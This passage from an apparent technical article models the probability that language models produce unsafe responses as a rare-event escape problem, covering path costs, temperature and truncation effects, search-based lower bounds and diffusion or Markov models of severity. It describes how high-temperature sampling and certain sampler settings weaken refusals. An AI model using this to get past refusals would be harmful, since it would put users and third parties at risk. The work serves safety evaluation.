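In all of this, escape is desirable because the model leaves a failure and goes back to writing normal text. A safety evaluator worries about the opposite direction. The mathematics is the same whichever side is desirable, but it depends on how many ways there are to stay. A model stays in a loop by producing one particular text, so there is one list of gaps to work with. By contrast, a model can stay safe by writing any of an astronomical number of texts, each with its own gaps.

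### The cost of an unsafe response

Farid proves the result only for loops, but an elementary extension covers unsafe responses. Take a fixed prompt, a length limit of $L$ tokens and an absorbing unsafe event. At step $t$ of a response $y$, let $g_t(v)$ be the logit gap of candidate token $v$, which is zero for the top-scoring one. The path cost adds up the gaps of the tokens that the sampler actually chose:

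$$C(y)=\sum_t g_t(y_t).$$

Multiplying the softmax probabilities along the response gives

$$P_T(y)=\frac{e^{-C(y)/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(T)},\qquad Z_t(T)=\sum_v e^{-g_t(v)/T}.$$

The top token contributes exactly 1 to each $Z_t$, and every other token contributes at most 1. So $Z_t$ lies between 1 and the vocabulary size $|V|$, and the probability of a response $y$ is at most $e^{-C(y)/T}$.

Now add up the unsafe responses, counting each text at the token that first makes it unsafe. If there are $N$ of them and the cheapest costs $C_{\min}$, then

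$$|V|^{-L}\,e^{-C_{\min}/T}\;\le\;P_T(\text{unsafe})\;\le\;N\,e^{-C_{\min}/T}.$$

Neither $N$ nor $|V|^L$ depends on the temperature. After taking logarithms and multiplying by $-T$, their contributions vanish as $T$ goes to zero, which leaves

$$-T\ln P_T(\text{unsafe})\to C_{\min}.$$

The barrier is therefore the lowest path cost among all unsafe responses. If the response made only of top-scoring tokens is unsafe, the barrier is zero and lowering the sampling temperature doesn't help.

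This is related to an established theory, but simpler. *Metastability for general dynamics with rare transitions* (Cirillo, Nardi and Sohier, 2014) studies processes in which each possible step has a fixed number that determines how quickly its probability vanishes as the noise goes to zero. Softmax sampling has this property, and the number is the logit gap. But the paper's theorems assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and a growing text can't return to an earlier state.

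That difference affects the size of the barrier. If two climbs of height 3 have an equally deep valley between them, a bead can rest in that valley and try the second climb any number of times, so its escape time grows like $e^{3/T}$. A response with a length limit allows only a limited number of tries, so the gaps along it add up and the probability of making both climbs falls like $e^{-6/T}$.

The limit is guaranteed to be accurate only at temperatures far below those used in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length limit of 500 tokens, $L\ln|V|$ is about 5,400, so the lower half of the inequality guarantees that $-T\ln P$ is within 1 of the barrier only if the temperature is below 0.0002. The true probability may show its low-temperature behavior at much higher temperatures, as it does for loops, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

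The total logit gap between a given response's tokens and the top tokens is easy to compute. At $T=1$, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the top token at each step are enough. Any known unsafe response therefore gives an upper bound on the barrier. A lower bound is much harder to get, because it requires showing that no unsafe response has a total gap below that bound.

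### Why the path cost is not the log-probability

The probability of a response at $T=1$ cannot replace the gaps. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities separately at every step, by a factor that depends on the text so far. Squaring the probability at $T=1$ therefore does not give the probability at $T=0.5$, even up to a constant. A response that passes through many steps with several good candidates has a low probability at $T=1$, even if each token it uses is nearly as probable as the top token.

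In an example 60-token response, the top token at every step has one serious rival, whose logit is 1.5 lower. The model samples the rival at four steps, so the path cost is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

| Temperature | Upper limit from the path cost | Actual probability of this response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5\times10^{-3}$ | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.5 | $6.1\times10^{-6}$ | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.25 | $3.8\times10^{-11}$ | $3.3\times10^{-11}$ |

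Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes this response about 24 times more likely, because the sampler picks the top token more reliably at the other 56 steps. The falling probability of the four departures outweighs this effect only at lower temperatures. Squaring the probability at $T=1$ would have given $2\times10^{-16}$ at $T=0.5$.

The response is also one of many like it, because there are 487,635 ways to place four departures among 60 steps. If all of them led to unsafe text, their total probability at $T=1$ would be 0.7%, although no single one has a probability above about one in 70 million.

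### When many expensive routes outweigh a cheap one

The path with the lowest barrier determines the outcome only if the other paths aren't numerous enough to outweigh it. Suppose a model can become unsafe either by starting its answer with an agreeable token instead of a refusal, at a logit gap of 6, or by producing an unsafe token at any of 1,000 later points, each with a gap of 12. For simplicity, assume that one such token is enough.

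| Temperature | Unsafe through the first token | Unsafe through a later slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.0067 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.0025 | 0.0061 |
| 0.7 | $1.9\times10^{-4}$ | $3.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.5 | $6\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-8}$ |

The two routes are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.87. Above that temperature, the route with a thousand chances is more likely because it has so many, even though each is less likely than the other route's single chance. Below it, the single-chance route is more likely. Physicists describe this as a competition between energy and entropy. For example, a wide mountain pass can be crossed more often than a lower but narrower one.

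Suppose an evaluator measures total unsafe rates of 5.1% at a temperature of 1.2 and 0.86% at 1.0, then extrapolates in $1/T$. The fitted barrier is 10.7, and the forecast at a temperature of 0.5 is $2\times10^{-7}$. The true rate is about 30 times higher. The evaluator would also be studying the wrong failures, since 87% of the unsafe responses at 1.2 come from late slips and more than 99% of those at 0.5 come from the first token. More data at high temperature wouldn't fix either problem.

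The number of routes still matters when the temperature is below 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that ordinary low-temperature sampling favors tokens with several unlikely completions, whereas sharpening the probabilities of whole responses favors tokens with a few very likely ones. A token that can lead to many different unsafe answers can therefore matter more than the probability of its best continuation suggests.

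At high temperature, a model can depart from its greedy response and still refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at a temperature of 2. For Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy response within four tokens, but about half of these still opened with a recognizable refusal in other words. Only about 7% of all samples on that benchmark failed to be coherent refusals. Estimating the risk from the gap between the top token and its closest rival would therefore badly overstate it, because many departures from the greedy text lead to another refusal.

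Even so, Howard and colleagues found that sampling weakened refusals in every model. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 84% to 98% of sampled responses remained refusals. In ten attempts, 14.5% to 38% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, though not necessarily a harmful one. For prompts that a model answers harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at a temperature of 2 were harmful. These rates are large enough to measure by counting samples, but in the two-route example, late slips at a temperature of 2 would spoil 92% of responses and hide the first-token exit almost completely.

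### Searching for cheap unsafe responses

If the most probable route to a harmful response matters at low temperature, one can search for it directly instead of waiting for it to appear in samples. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree and explore a small part of it. Their search repeatedly selects one partial text and extends it by each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. It prioritizes partial texts that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful responses. They measure this resemblance using the difference between the model's average activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, all from an unrestricted model.

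When the judge flags a partial text, the search adds that text's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. After using half its budget this way, it extends the most promising texts with top-scoring tokens until they turn unsafe or reach 128 tokens. The total is a lower bound on the true probability because the flagged branches don't overlap and an unsafe text stays unsafe however it continues. The bound still holds if the search chooses branches poorly, but it will be lower.

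The budget was 1,000 tokens per setting, enough for roughly 10 to 100 responses with ordinary sampling. In most settings, ordinary sampling found nothing unsafe, which gave a lower limit of zero and upper limits of 4% to 28%. The table shows the lower bounds from the search for five of the seven experiments, all with top-k sampling at $k=10$. The models are Microsoft's Phi-4 and two small Llama models from Meta.

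| Request and model | $T=0.2$ | $T=0.4$ | $T=0.6$ | $T=0.8$ | $T=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, claiming authorization (Phi-4) | 0 | $4\times10^{-34}$ | $8\times10^{-23}$ | $1\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Explosives (Llama 3.2 3B) | $4\times10^{-19}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | $8\times10^{-8}$ | $6\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Network intrusion (Llama 3.2 3B) | $4\times10^{-28}$ | $1\times10^{-14}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | $9\times10^{-12}$ | $8\times10^{-10}$ |
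| Robbery (Llama 3.2 3B) | $6\times10^{-10}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ | $9\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Explosives (Llama 3.1 8B) | $8\times10^{-40}$ | $6\times10^{-20}$ | $3\times10^{-16}$ | $4\times10^{-15}$ | $1\times10^{-17}$ |

In most of the experiments, the judge is a list of forbidden words. Some flagged texts begin with a warning or a partial refusal and then mention one of the words, so the bounds apply to the appearance of those words, not to how useful the answer would be to a criminal.

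The second row is the obvious one to compare with the Arrhenius law. Plotting the natural logarithm of the bound against $1/T$ gives these points:

| $T$ | $1/T$ | Log of the bound | Steepness up to the next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.00 | −42.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | −22.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | −16.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | −14.3 | −1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −14.7 | |

Between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.4, the curve's steepness is close to 8, which would be the barrier if the law held exactly. Above 0.6 the curve flattens, and between 0.8 and 1.0 the bound falls slightly as the temperature rises.

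The 60-token example shows how this can happen. Raising the temperature makes a fixed response's unlikely tokens more likely, but the response loses probability at every step where it takes the top token. In a bound made of a limited number of responses, the loss can eventually outweigh the gain. The true probability of an unsafe response does not follow the bound, because a higher temperature also adds probability from a huge number of responses that the search never visited.

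The points bend the opposite way from those in the two-route example. A line through the bounds at temperatures 0.6 and 0.8 would predict about $6\times10^{-15}$ at 0.2, roughly 16,000 times the bound the search found there. In the two-route example, the forecast extrapolated from high temperatures was too low. So an evaluator who has only high-temperature results can't assume they know whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

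Phi-4 comes closer to a straight line. Its bound rises by twenty orders of magnitude between temperatures 0.4 and 1.0, and the steepness stays between 29 and 31. Continuing the line to 0.2, where the search found no unsafe response, would put the bound near $10^{-66}$. The robbery prompt is less regular, and its bound drops 25-fold between 0.4 and 0.6. The search runs separately at each temperature and may find different texts, so this drop could reflect the search more than the model.

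For these reasons the bounds illustrate the law but don't test it. Two more experiments with Llama 3.1 8B show how loose the bounds can be. For a robbery request at $T=1$, ordinary sampling found forbidden words in 8.6% of responses, while the search gave a lower bound of $4\times10^{-9}$. For a network intrusion request, sampling found 4.7% and the search gave $5\times10^{-16}$. The 95% intervals for the sampled rates are wide, at 2% to 21% and 0.6% to 16%, but even their low ends are at least a million times higher than the bounds. At this temperature, unsafe text is spread over so many responses that a search through a few thousand branches finds almost none of its total probability.

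The bounds are more useful at low temperature, where they limit how high the barrier can be. If a single response accounts for the bound of $4\times10^{-19}$ at $T=0.2$, its path cost is at most $0.2\times 42.4$, or about 8.5. The search can sum at most about 5,500 flagged texts, so even if all of them contributed equally, the lowest path cost would be at most 10.2. The explosives request to the 3B model therefore has a barrier of at most 10.2 under this sampler and word list. The barrier could be much lower if the search missed a flagged response with a lower path cost.

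One could compare temperatures more cleanly by pooling the unsafe responses that the search finds at any temperature, storing the logits along each one, and recomputing their probabilities at every temperature, as Farid does for loops. The resulting curve would still be a lower bound, but differences in what the search found at each temperature would no longer affect its shape.

### Routes that truncation closes

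Truncation can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero, which lowering the temperature never does. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) uses the term "active set" for the tokens that remain possible at a step. A response with any token outside the active set can't occur, so its path cost is effectively infinite.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call a step in a repetition loop locked when it has no exit. Under top-p sampling with a threshold above one half, a step is locked exactly when the loop token's probability reaches the threshold. Min-p sampling, which keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, locks a step when the next most likely token falls below that fraction. They fed eleven open models repeated sentences, list items and code snippets. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the phrases were completely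 locked by the end, depending on the model, compared with none under plain temperature sampling.

The same rule applies to a refusal or any other safe text. In the two-route example, the top token at each exit has a probability well over 90% at $T=1$, so top-p sampling at 0.9 would close the first-token exit and all thousand later ones, reducing the risk from 0.86% to zero.

However, truncation applies to each step separately, while temperature acts on the total gap across the response. Suppose one response departs from the top token once, with a gap of 6, and another takes a close runner-up twelve times, with a gap of 1 each time. The total gaps are 6 and 12, so plain sampling at low temperature is more likely to produce the first response. But truncation can rule out the first response and still allow the second. If the runner-up is the only serious alternative at each step, it has a probability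 of 27% at $T=1$, so top-p at 0.9 keeps it.

Truncation also makes the remaining tokens more likely, because the sampler redistributes the probability of the discarded ones. At a threshold of 0.9, this multiplies each remaining token's probability by at most 1.11. The increase could reach a factor of 3.5 over twelve steps, and much more over a long response. A truncated sampler may therefore produce a particular unsafe response more often than a plain one does, provided that truncation removes none of the response's tokens.

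Setting top-k to 10 may have closed a route to an unsafe response in Nazeri and colleagues' explosives experiment with the 8B model. At $T=1$, their bound was $1\times10^{-17}$ with top-k at 10 and $2\times10^{-7}$ with top-k at 20. The jump could occur because the unsafe response needs a token ranked between 11th and 20th, or because of a lucky choice of branches in the larger tree, and the bounds alone don't show which explanation is right. The top-k setting made almost no difference for the explosives request to the 3B model.

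Truncation also complicates extrapolation, because the result depends on whether the software truncates before or after applying the temperature. Chen and Wang note that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default, so the set of possible responses is the same at all temperatures. The widely used Transformers library applies the temperature first, so lowering it can rule out more responses. In the three-token vocabulary with logits 5, 3 and 0, top-p at 0.9 then keeps two tokens at $T=1$ but only one at $T=0.5$.

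With a single rival at a gap of $\Delta$, the exit closes under this order once

$$T\le\frac{\Delta}{\ln\!\big(p/(1-p)\big)},$$

a threshold that Farid derives for loops. For $p=0.9$ the denominator is 2.2, so a gap of 2 is open at $T=1$ and closed below about 0.91. A plot of the log rate against $1/T$ would then have sudden drops wherever a route closes, and a straight line fitted on the warm side would pass over them. An evaluator who wants to use the Arrhenius law should therefore truncate first, or switch truncation off and accept that the measured rate belongs to a different sampler from the one in use.

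Repetition penalties need similar care, because many samplers subtract a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared. If the top token has appeared before and the unsafe alternative hasn't, a penalty of 1 reduces the gap between their logits by 1. At $T=0.5$, this multiplies the odds of the unsafe token relative to the top token by $e^2$, or about 7. Path costs are meaningful only if they are computed from the logits that the sampler actually uses.

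Decoding refusals greedily is one way to close exits without changing the sampler for other requests. Howard and colleagues first generate the opening greedily. If it develops into a refusal, their system returns the greedy response. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples as usual. At a temperature of 2, this raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Most of the remaining losses came from refusals whose wording the system didn't recognize. The method can't help with a prompt that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding.

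A model can stay in a loop even when it is possible to leave. Chen and Wang ran two models at a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, so every loop had an exit, and asked for structured output such as tables and lists. Out of 360 responses from each model, 53 and 40 respectively still looped until they hit the limit of 3,000 tokens, compared with 59 and 54 with truncation. The same ambiguity applies to unsafe responses, except that the exit leads into the failure instead of out of it. A few thousand safe samples can't show whether truncation has closed every unsafe route or left some open with a combined probability of one in a million.

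## Testing whether a diffusion model describes the text

Each path cost applies to a single response, and there are too many responses to list. An evaluator could instead ignore the tokens and track one number, such as how hostile the text has become so far. If that number moved like the bead in the double well, the evaluator could fit its drift and noise to ordinary transcripts and use them to calculate the escape rate. One published model of this kind has no unsafe state to escape to, but that is easy to fix. The harder problem is that text may not behave like a diffusion, a process that moves by many small random steps.

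### Carson's severity model

Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, considers a language model that reasons step by step before it answers. The worry is that a biased remark early in the reasoning leads to worse ones later. In Carson's model, the severity $x$ of the text runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

$$dx = \mu(x)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW,\qquad \mu(x) = \alpha x(1-x) - \beta x^2 + \gamma.$$

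The drift $\mu$ has three parts. Existing bias produces more bias with strength $\alpha$, safety training reduces it with strength $\beta$, and a small constant $\gamma$ represents bias that appears spontaneously. The noise $\sigma(x)=\sigma_0+\sigma_1x$ grows with severity. A short interval $dt$ corresponds to a small batch of tokens.

The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the severity of a large collection of texts spreads out over time. If $P(x,t)$ is the probability density of severity at time $t$, then

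$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\mu P\big] + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\big[\sigma^2 P\big].$$

The first term on the right moves the distribution along the drift, and the second widens it. Carson also sets a threshold $x_{\text{harm}}$ and asks when severity first reaches it. The mean first-passage time $\tau(x)$ from a starting severity $x$ satisfies

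$$\mu(x)\,\tau'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(x)\,\tau''(x) = -1,$$

with $\tau = 0$ at the threshold and $\tau' = 0$ at $x=0$, where severity can fall no further.

The main claim is that behavior changes sharply at $\alpha=\beta$. Below that point, severity should stay near zero. Above it, severity should rise toward 1 once it passes $x_c = (\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)$. Texts should also recover from disturbances more slowly as they near the transition. Carson does not fit the equation to the output of a language model, and the plotted trajectories are simulations of it.

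The equation has no such transition. Collecting terms gives $\mu(x) = \gamma + \alpha x - (\alpha+\beta)x^2$, a downward parabola that equals $\gamma$ at $x=0$ and $\gamma-\beta$ at $x=1$. If $\gamma$ is positive but smaller than $\beta$, the drift crosses zero exactly once in between, at

$$x^* = \frac{\alpha+\sqrt{\alpha^2+4\gamma(\alpha+\beta)}}{2(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The drift raises severity when it is below this point and lowers it when it is above. The table shows what happens as $\alpha$ passes $\beta=1$, with $\gamma=0.01$ as in Carson's figure. The last column gives the height of the climb from the stable point to a harm threshold of 0.8. If the noise is constant, this height serves as the barrier.

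| $\alpha$ | Stable severity | Rate of return to it | Climb to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.101 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.067 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.060 |
| 1.1 | 0.53 | 1.14 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 1.53 | 0.035 |

As $\alpha$ passes through 1, the stable severity rises smoothly and recovery gets faster instead of slower, so $\alpha=1$ is not a critical point. The drift at the supposed threshold $x_c$ is $\beta x_c+\gamma$, which is positive, so $x_c$ is not a threshold. The drift has a critical point only at $\alpha=0$ with $\gamma=0$, where zero severity stops being stable.

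The model has only one valley and no ridge, so a text whose severity reaches 0.8 by chance drifts back to the same stable point as every other text. Noise that varies with severity can sometimes produce a second peak in the distribution, but not when $\gamma$ exceeds $\sigma_0\sigma_1$, as it does in Carson's figure, where $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $\sigma_0\sigma_1$ is 0.005.

### A drift with two stable states

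A model of escape from safe behavior needs a drift that crosses zero three times. The simplest choice is

$$\mu(x) = -k\,x(x-a)(x-1),$$

with a safe state at 0, an unsafe state at 1 and a ridge at $a$ between them. The constant $k$ sets the overall strength of the drift. Integrating it from the safe state to the ridge gives the barrier

$$\Delta U = \frac{k\,a^3(2-a)}{12}.$$

The barrier for the way back is $k(1-a)^3(1+a)/12$, so a ridge closer to 0 makes escape easier and recovery harder.

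Three measurements would fix this model if the noise $D$ is constant:

- Insert a mildly hostile sentence into safe texts and time how quickly severity falls back. Near zero it decays at the rate $ka$.
- Measure the typical severity $s$ of safe texts, as the square root of the average of $x^2$. In this model $s^2 = D/(ka)$, so $s$ and $ka$ together give the noise.
- Find the severity at which about half of all continuations turn unsafe, which locates the ridge $a$.

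The third measurement is the hardest because ordinary safe transcripts rarely come near the ridge. An evaluator can write partial texts of intermediate severity and let the model continue them, but the model may continue these differently from texts in which it reached that severity on its own.

In terms of these quantities, the barrier divided by the noise is $a^2(2-a)/(12s^2)$, and $k$ cancels. Kramers' formula then gives an escape rate of

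$$r \approx \frac{ka\sqrt{1-a}}{\pi}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2(2-a)}{12\,s^2}\right).$$

This is twice the usual rate because severity can't fall below zero, which makes the safe valley half as wide. Suppose disturbances die away over 20 tokens, so that $ka=0.05$, and the ridge is at 0.6. About 7% of 500-token responses then escape if the typical severity is 0.10, but only about one in four million if it is 0.05. An evaluator who measures 0.055 when the true value is 0.05 would forecast a rate 18 times too high. Such a forecast would be useful only if the judge's scores were very precise near zero.

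The repair gives the diffusion model a state to escape to, but the shape of the drift is still a guess. The fitted model has to pass several tests before anyone relies on its escape rate.

### Estimating the drift and the noise

To estimate the drift at a given severity, find every moment at which a text has roughly that severity and look at how much it changes over the next step of length $\tau$. If $M_1$ is the average change and $M_2$ the average squared change, then

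$$\text{drift} = \frac{M_1}{\tau},\qquad \text{noise } D = \frac{M_2-M_1^2}{2\tau}.$$

Repeating this at every severity gives two curves. Each point where the drift changes from positive to negative is a stable state, so the double well should have two such points.

*Arctic bimodality reflects enhanced variability in the clear-cloudy transition rather than bistability* (Omanovic, van Hooft and colleagues, 2026) shows why this step is necessary. Over 15 winters on Svalbard, radiation measurements clustered around two values, one for clear skies and one for cloudy ones. The estimated drift has only one stable state, between the clusters, rather than the two that earlier researchers had suspected. The noise is strongest near that state, so the weather quickly leaves it and spends most of its time on either side.

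Clusters of safe and unsafe scores could arise in the same way. In an example by Omanovic and colleagues, a hidden quantity $\phi$ has a single valley and constant noise, but the instrument records $\text{erf}(1.5\phi)$, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. The recorded value spends 44% of its time in the outermost tenth of its range and less than 5% in the middle tenth. Many classifiers also use an S-shaped function to turn an internal score into a probability. Two peaks in a histogram of toxicity scores are therefore weak evidence of two stable states.

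The formulas for drift and noise are exact only as the step $\tau$ shrinks to zero, but the smallest possible step in text is one token. *Characterisation of a multistable turbulent wake* (2026), a study of fluid flow, avoids this problem by calculating the changes a candidate model predicts over a finite step and fitting those predictions to the data. The same method can be used for text with a step of one token or one sentence.

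An evaluator also can't treat the sampling temperature as the fitted noise level. Suppose the top token at every step lowers severity by 0.01, and the only alternative, whose logit is 2 lower, raises it by 0.1. At $T=1$ the sampler picks the alternative 12% of the time, and severity rises by 0.003 per token on average. At $T=0.5$ it picks the alternative 1.8% of the time, and severity falls by 0.008 per token on average. Lowering the temperature reverses the drift here, whereas in the double well it would only reduce the noise. A drift fitted at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another.

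### Checking for memory

Severity can be divided into levels, with a matrix $T$ giving the probabilities of moving between them in one step. If the probabilities of future severity depend only on current severity, the matrix for two steps should equal $T^2$. This condition is called the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation.

Suppose that, of the passages a judge scores as hostile, half are quotations and half are the model's own insults. With each new sentence, the text stays hostile with probability 0.1 if the passage was a quotation and 0.9 if it was an insult. Once it stops being hostile, it never becomes hostile again. The average one-step probability of staying hostile is 0.5, so a model based on the score alone predicts that 25% of the texts are still hostile after two sentences and 3% after five. The actual figures are 41% and 30%. The predictions are too low because the score doesn't distinguish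 quotations from insults, and the error grows with time.

Omanovic and colleagues found agreement in 39 of their 100 levels, all near the middle, and strong deviations elsewhere. In simulations of their fitted model, correlations decayed with a time constant of about 11 hours, compared with 24 hours in the observations. The model still reproduced the two peaks of the histogram, even when they fitted it to the first ten years of data and predicted the remaining five, so a model can match the histogram well and still have a serious error in timing.

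Longer steps can reduce memory, because short-lived influences die out within a step. Omanovic and colleagues chose 10-minute steps partly for this reason, but the changes fit a diffusion less well when the steps were longer than that. An evaluator who uses sentences instead of tokens as steps faces the same trade-off.

The user also influences how a conversation changes between turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how closely a language model's internal activations resemble those of its usual helpful persona. The model's position on this scale depended more on the latest user message than on its previous position. A model of severity over turns therefore needs the user's messages as an input, or its fitted noise will partly reflect the particular users in the sample.

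### Looking for jumps

Diffusions have no jumps, but one token can reverse the meaning of a text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with an invented reply to someone asking whether to text a toxic partner. "Don't" is healthy advice, "don't block" is not, and "don't block your healing" is healthy again. The single-token choice in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment is a real example of such a reversal.

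Jumps show up in the higher moments of the changes. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) shows that for a diffusion with Gaussian noise, only the mean and the variance contribute in the limit of short steps. For Gaussian changes with little average drift, the average fourth power $M_4$ should be close to $3M_2^2$, where $M_2$ is the average square. A second check is the ratio $M_6/(5M_4)$, where $M_6$ is the average sixth power. It grows in proportion to the step length for a diffusion, but stays roughly constant over short steps if jumps dominate. In the Arctic data, the fourth moments were larger than the Gaussian value, but the second check pointed to a diffusion, so Omanovic and colleagues accepted the model as an approximation.

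Suppose 99% of tokens change a text's severity by 0.01 up or down, and 1% change it by 0.3. The rare tokens account for 90% of the variance, and $M_4$ is 27 times $3M_2^2$. A diffusion with the same variance has a standard deviation of 0.032 per token, so the probability of a change of 0.3 or more in a single step is about $10^{-21}$. In the text, a change that large happens once every 100 tokens on average. If the ridge is less than 0.3 away, the frequency of upward jumps determines the escape rate, not the fitted barrier.

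Adding a term for skewness doesn't help because, by Pawula's theorem, the expansion in higher moments either stops by the second term or continues forever. *Dynamic Alignment or Angular Persistence?* (2026) discusses this theorem and notes that if jumps matter, working directly with the probabilities of finite steps is more general.

### Do texts with equal severity have equal risk?

Severity is an adequate summary only if texts with the same severity have the same probability of becoming unsafe, called the committor. To test this, we can take 100 partial texts with a severity of 0.4 and let the model continue each one 100 times, then measure the fraction of continuations that become unsafe for each text. If every text has a committor of 0.2, these fractions should have a standard deviation of 0.04 from sampling alone. If half the texts have a committor of 0.05 and half have 0.35, the standard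 deviation should be about 0.15.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest published measurement. It stopped Qwen3-8B after its first 10 tokens, sampled 16 continuations of each opening, and compared the unsafe fraction with the scores of existing safety classifiers. On one set of 1,000 prompts, the root-mean-square error was 0.63 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.34 for a version of Qwen3Guard that reads text as it appears. These classifiers judge the text they are given, so a poor match is unsurprising. The mismatch also doesn't prove that the classifiers fail the test, because a score could be on the wrong scale and still rank the texts correctly.

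A classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on the continuations had a typical error of only 0.12. It uses the probabilities of candidate tokens at each step, and a version that uses only the chosen tokens did nearly as well. Sampling noise explains part of the error, since estimates from 16 continuations differed from estimates from 128 by about 0.07. A single learned number can therefore come close to the committor when the risk is large. But with an error of about 0.1, the classifier can hardly distinguish an opening with a risk of one in a million from one with a risk of one in a hundred.

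Agreement between group averages is weaker evidence. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests a model in its normal state and in five states based on the Big Five personality traits. Across these states, the average position of the model's activations along one direction correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate. But two prompts at the same position could still carry very different risks.

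### Predicting held-out first-passage times

A diffusion model can approximately pass every earlier test and still give a poor escape rate, because the rate depends exponentially on quantities that the model only approximates, so small errors can become large ones. The most direct check is to fit the model on some responses and predict when others first turn unsafe. The prediction should cover the whole distribution of those times, such as the fraction of responses that have turned unsafe by tokens 50, 100 and 200. It should also be more accurate than a table of how often the responses used for fitting first turned unsafe at each position.

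This test requires a large enough sample of escapes. With 100 escapes, the 95% margin of error on the total rate is about 20%. For a risk of one in a million, collecting that many would take about 100 million responses, so in practice the evaluator has to make escapes more common by using an easier prompt, a higher temperature or a lower threshold. Passing the test under these conditions supports the forecast for the rare event only if escapes follow the same routes in both cases.

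### Markov chain models of refusal

A model with a few discrete states, such as refusing, answering harmlessly and producing harm, has no difficulty with jumps. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, use Markov chains to study how training could make refusals permanent. Let $Q$ contain the transition probabilities among the states from which harm is still possible, $Q_{\text{harm}}$ the probabilities of moving from those states directly into harm, and $p_0$ the starting probabilities. The probability of ever reaching harm is

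$$p_0^{\top}(I-Q)^{-1}Q_{\text{harm}}\mathbf{1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The inverse matrix gives the expected number of visits to each state, so the formula adds up all the chances of moving into harm.

The formula is exact if the state is the whole context, as it is for Kapoor and colleagues, but the matrix is then far too large to fill in. If an evaluator instead groups all texts into three states, every text in a group must have the same chance of moving to each of the other two groups. Otherwise the chain has hidden memory, as in the example of quotations and insults.

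Kao and colleagues assume that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model never answers after it has refused. Suppose a model starts 99% of its responses with a refusal, and half of the rest become unsafe. If refusals are permanent, the risk is 0.5%. If the model instead has a 0.002 probability of switching from refusing to answering at each of ten sentences, and half of those answers become unsafe, the risk is 1.5%. Assuming permanent refusals would miss two thirds of that risk. Nazeri and colleagues treat only harm as absorbing, which is safer for an upper estimate of risk.

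A second assumption is that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) amounts to repeatedly adding a matrix to the transition probabilities. In the paper's two-state example, a refusal starts with a 70% chance of continuing. After 65 updates of the stated size, the sum in the proof gives impossible probabilities of 1.51 for continuing and $-0.51$ for leaving. Kao and colleagues recognize this problem and rescale the entries in their numerical experiments. The examples use invented matrices, so they show what would follow if training worked this way but don't measure how permanent refusals are in a real model.

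### Models fitted to conversations and hidden states

Researchers have also fitted drift models to real output. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of several open models differed from those of GPT-4.1 over eight to ten turns. They fitted the change in this divergence $D_t$ from one turn to the next with a straight line,

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

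A negative $b$ suggests a force that restores the divergence to an equilibrium at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of the user's goal.

However, a straight line crosses zero only once, so this method can't detect a second stable state. The negative slope also doesn't by itself show a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random number, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be $-1$. The measured quantity is faithfulness to a task, which may not have the same dynamics as safety.

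Other studies use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. Some simplify the problem so much that they barely address escape. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) keeps only the activations for the last token and assumes greedy decoding, so it drops the earlier context and the noise. The "harm trajectories" in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) run through the layers of the network as it processes a prompt, and they include no random draws and no waiting time in tokens.

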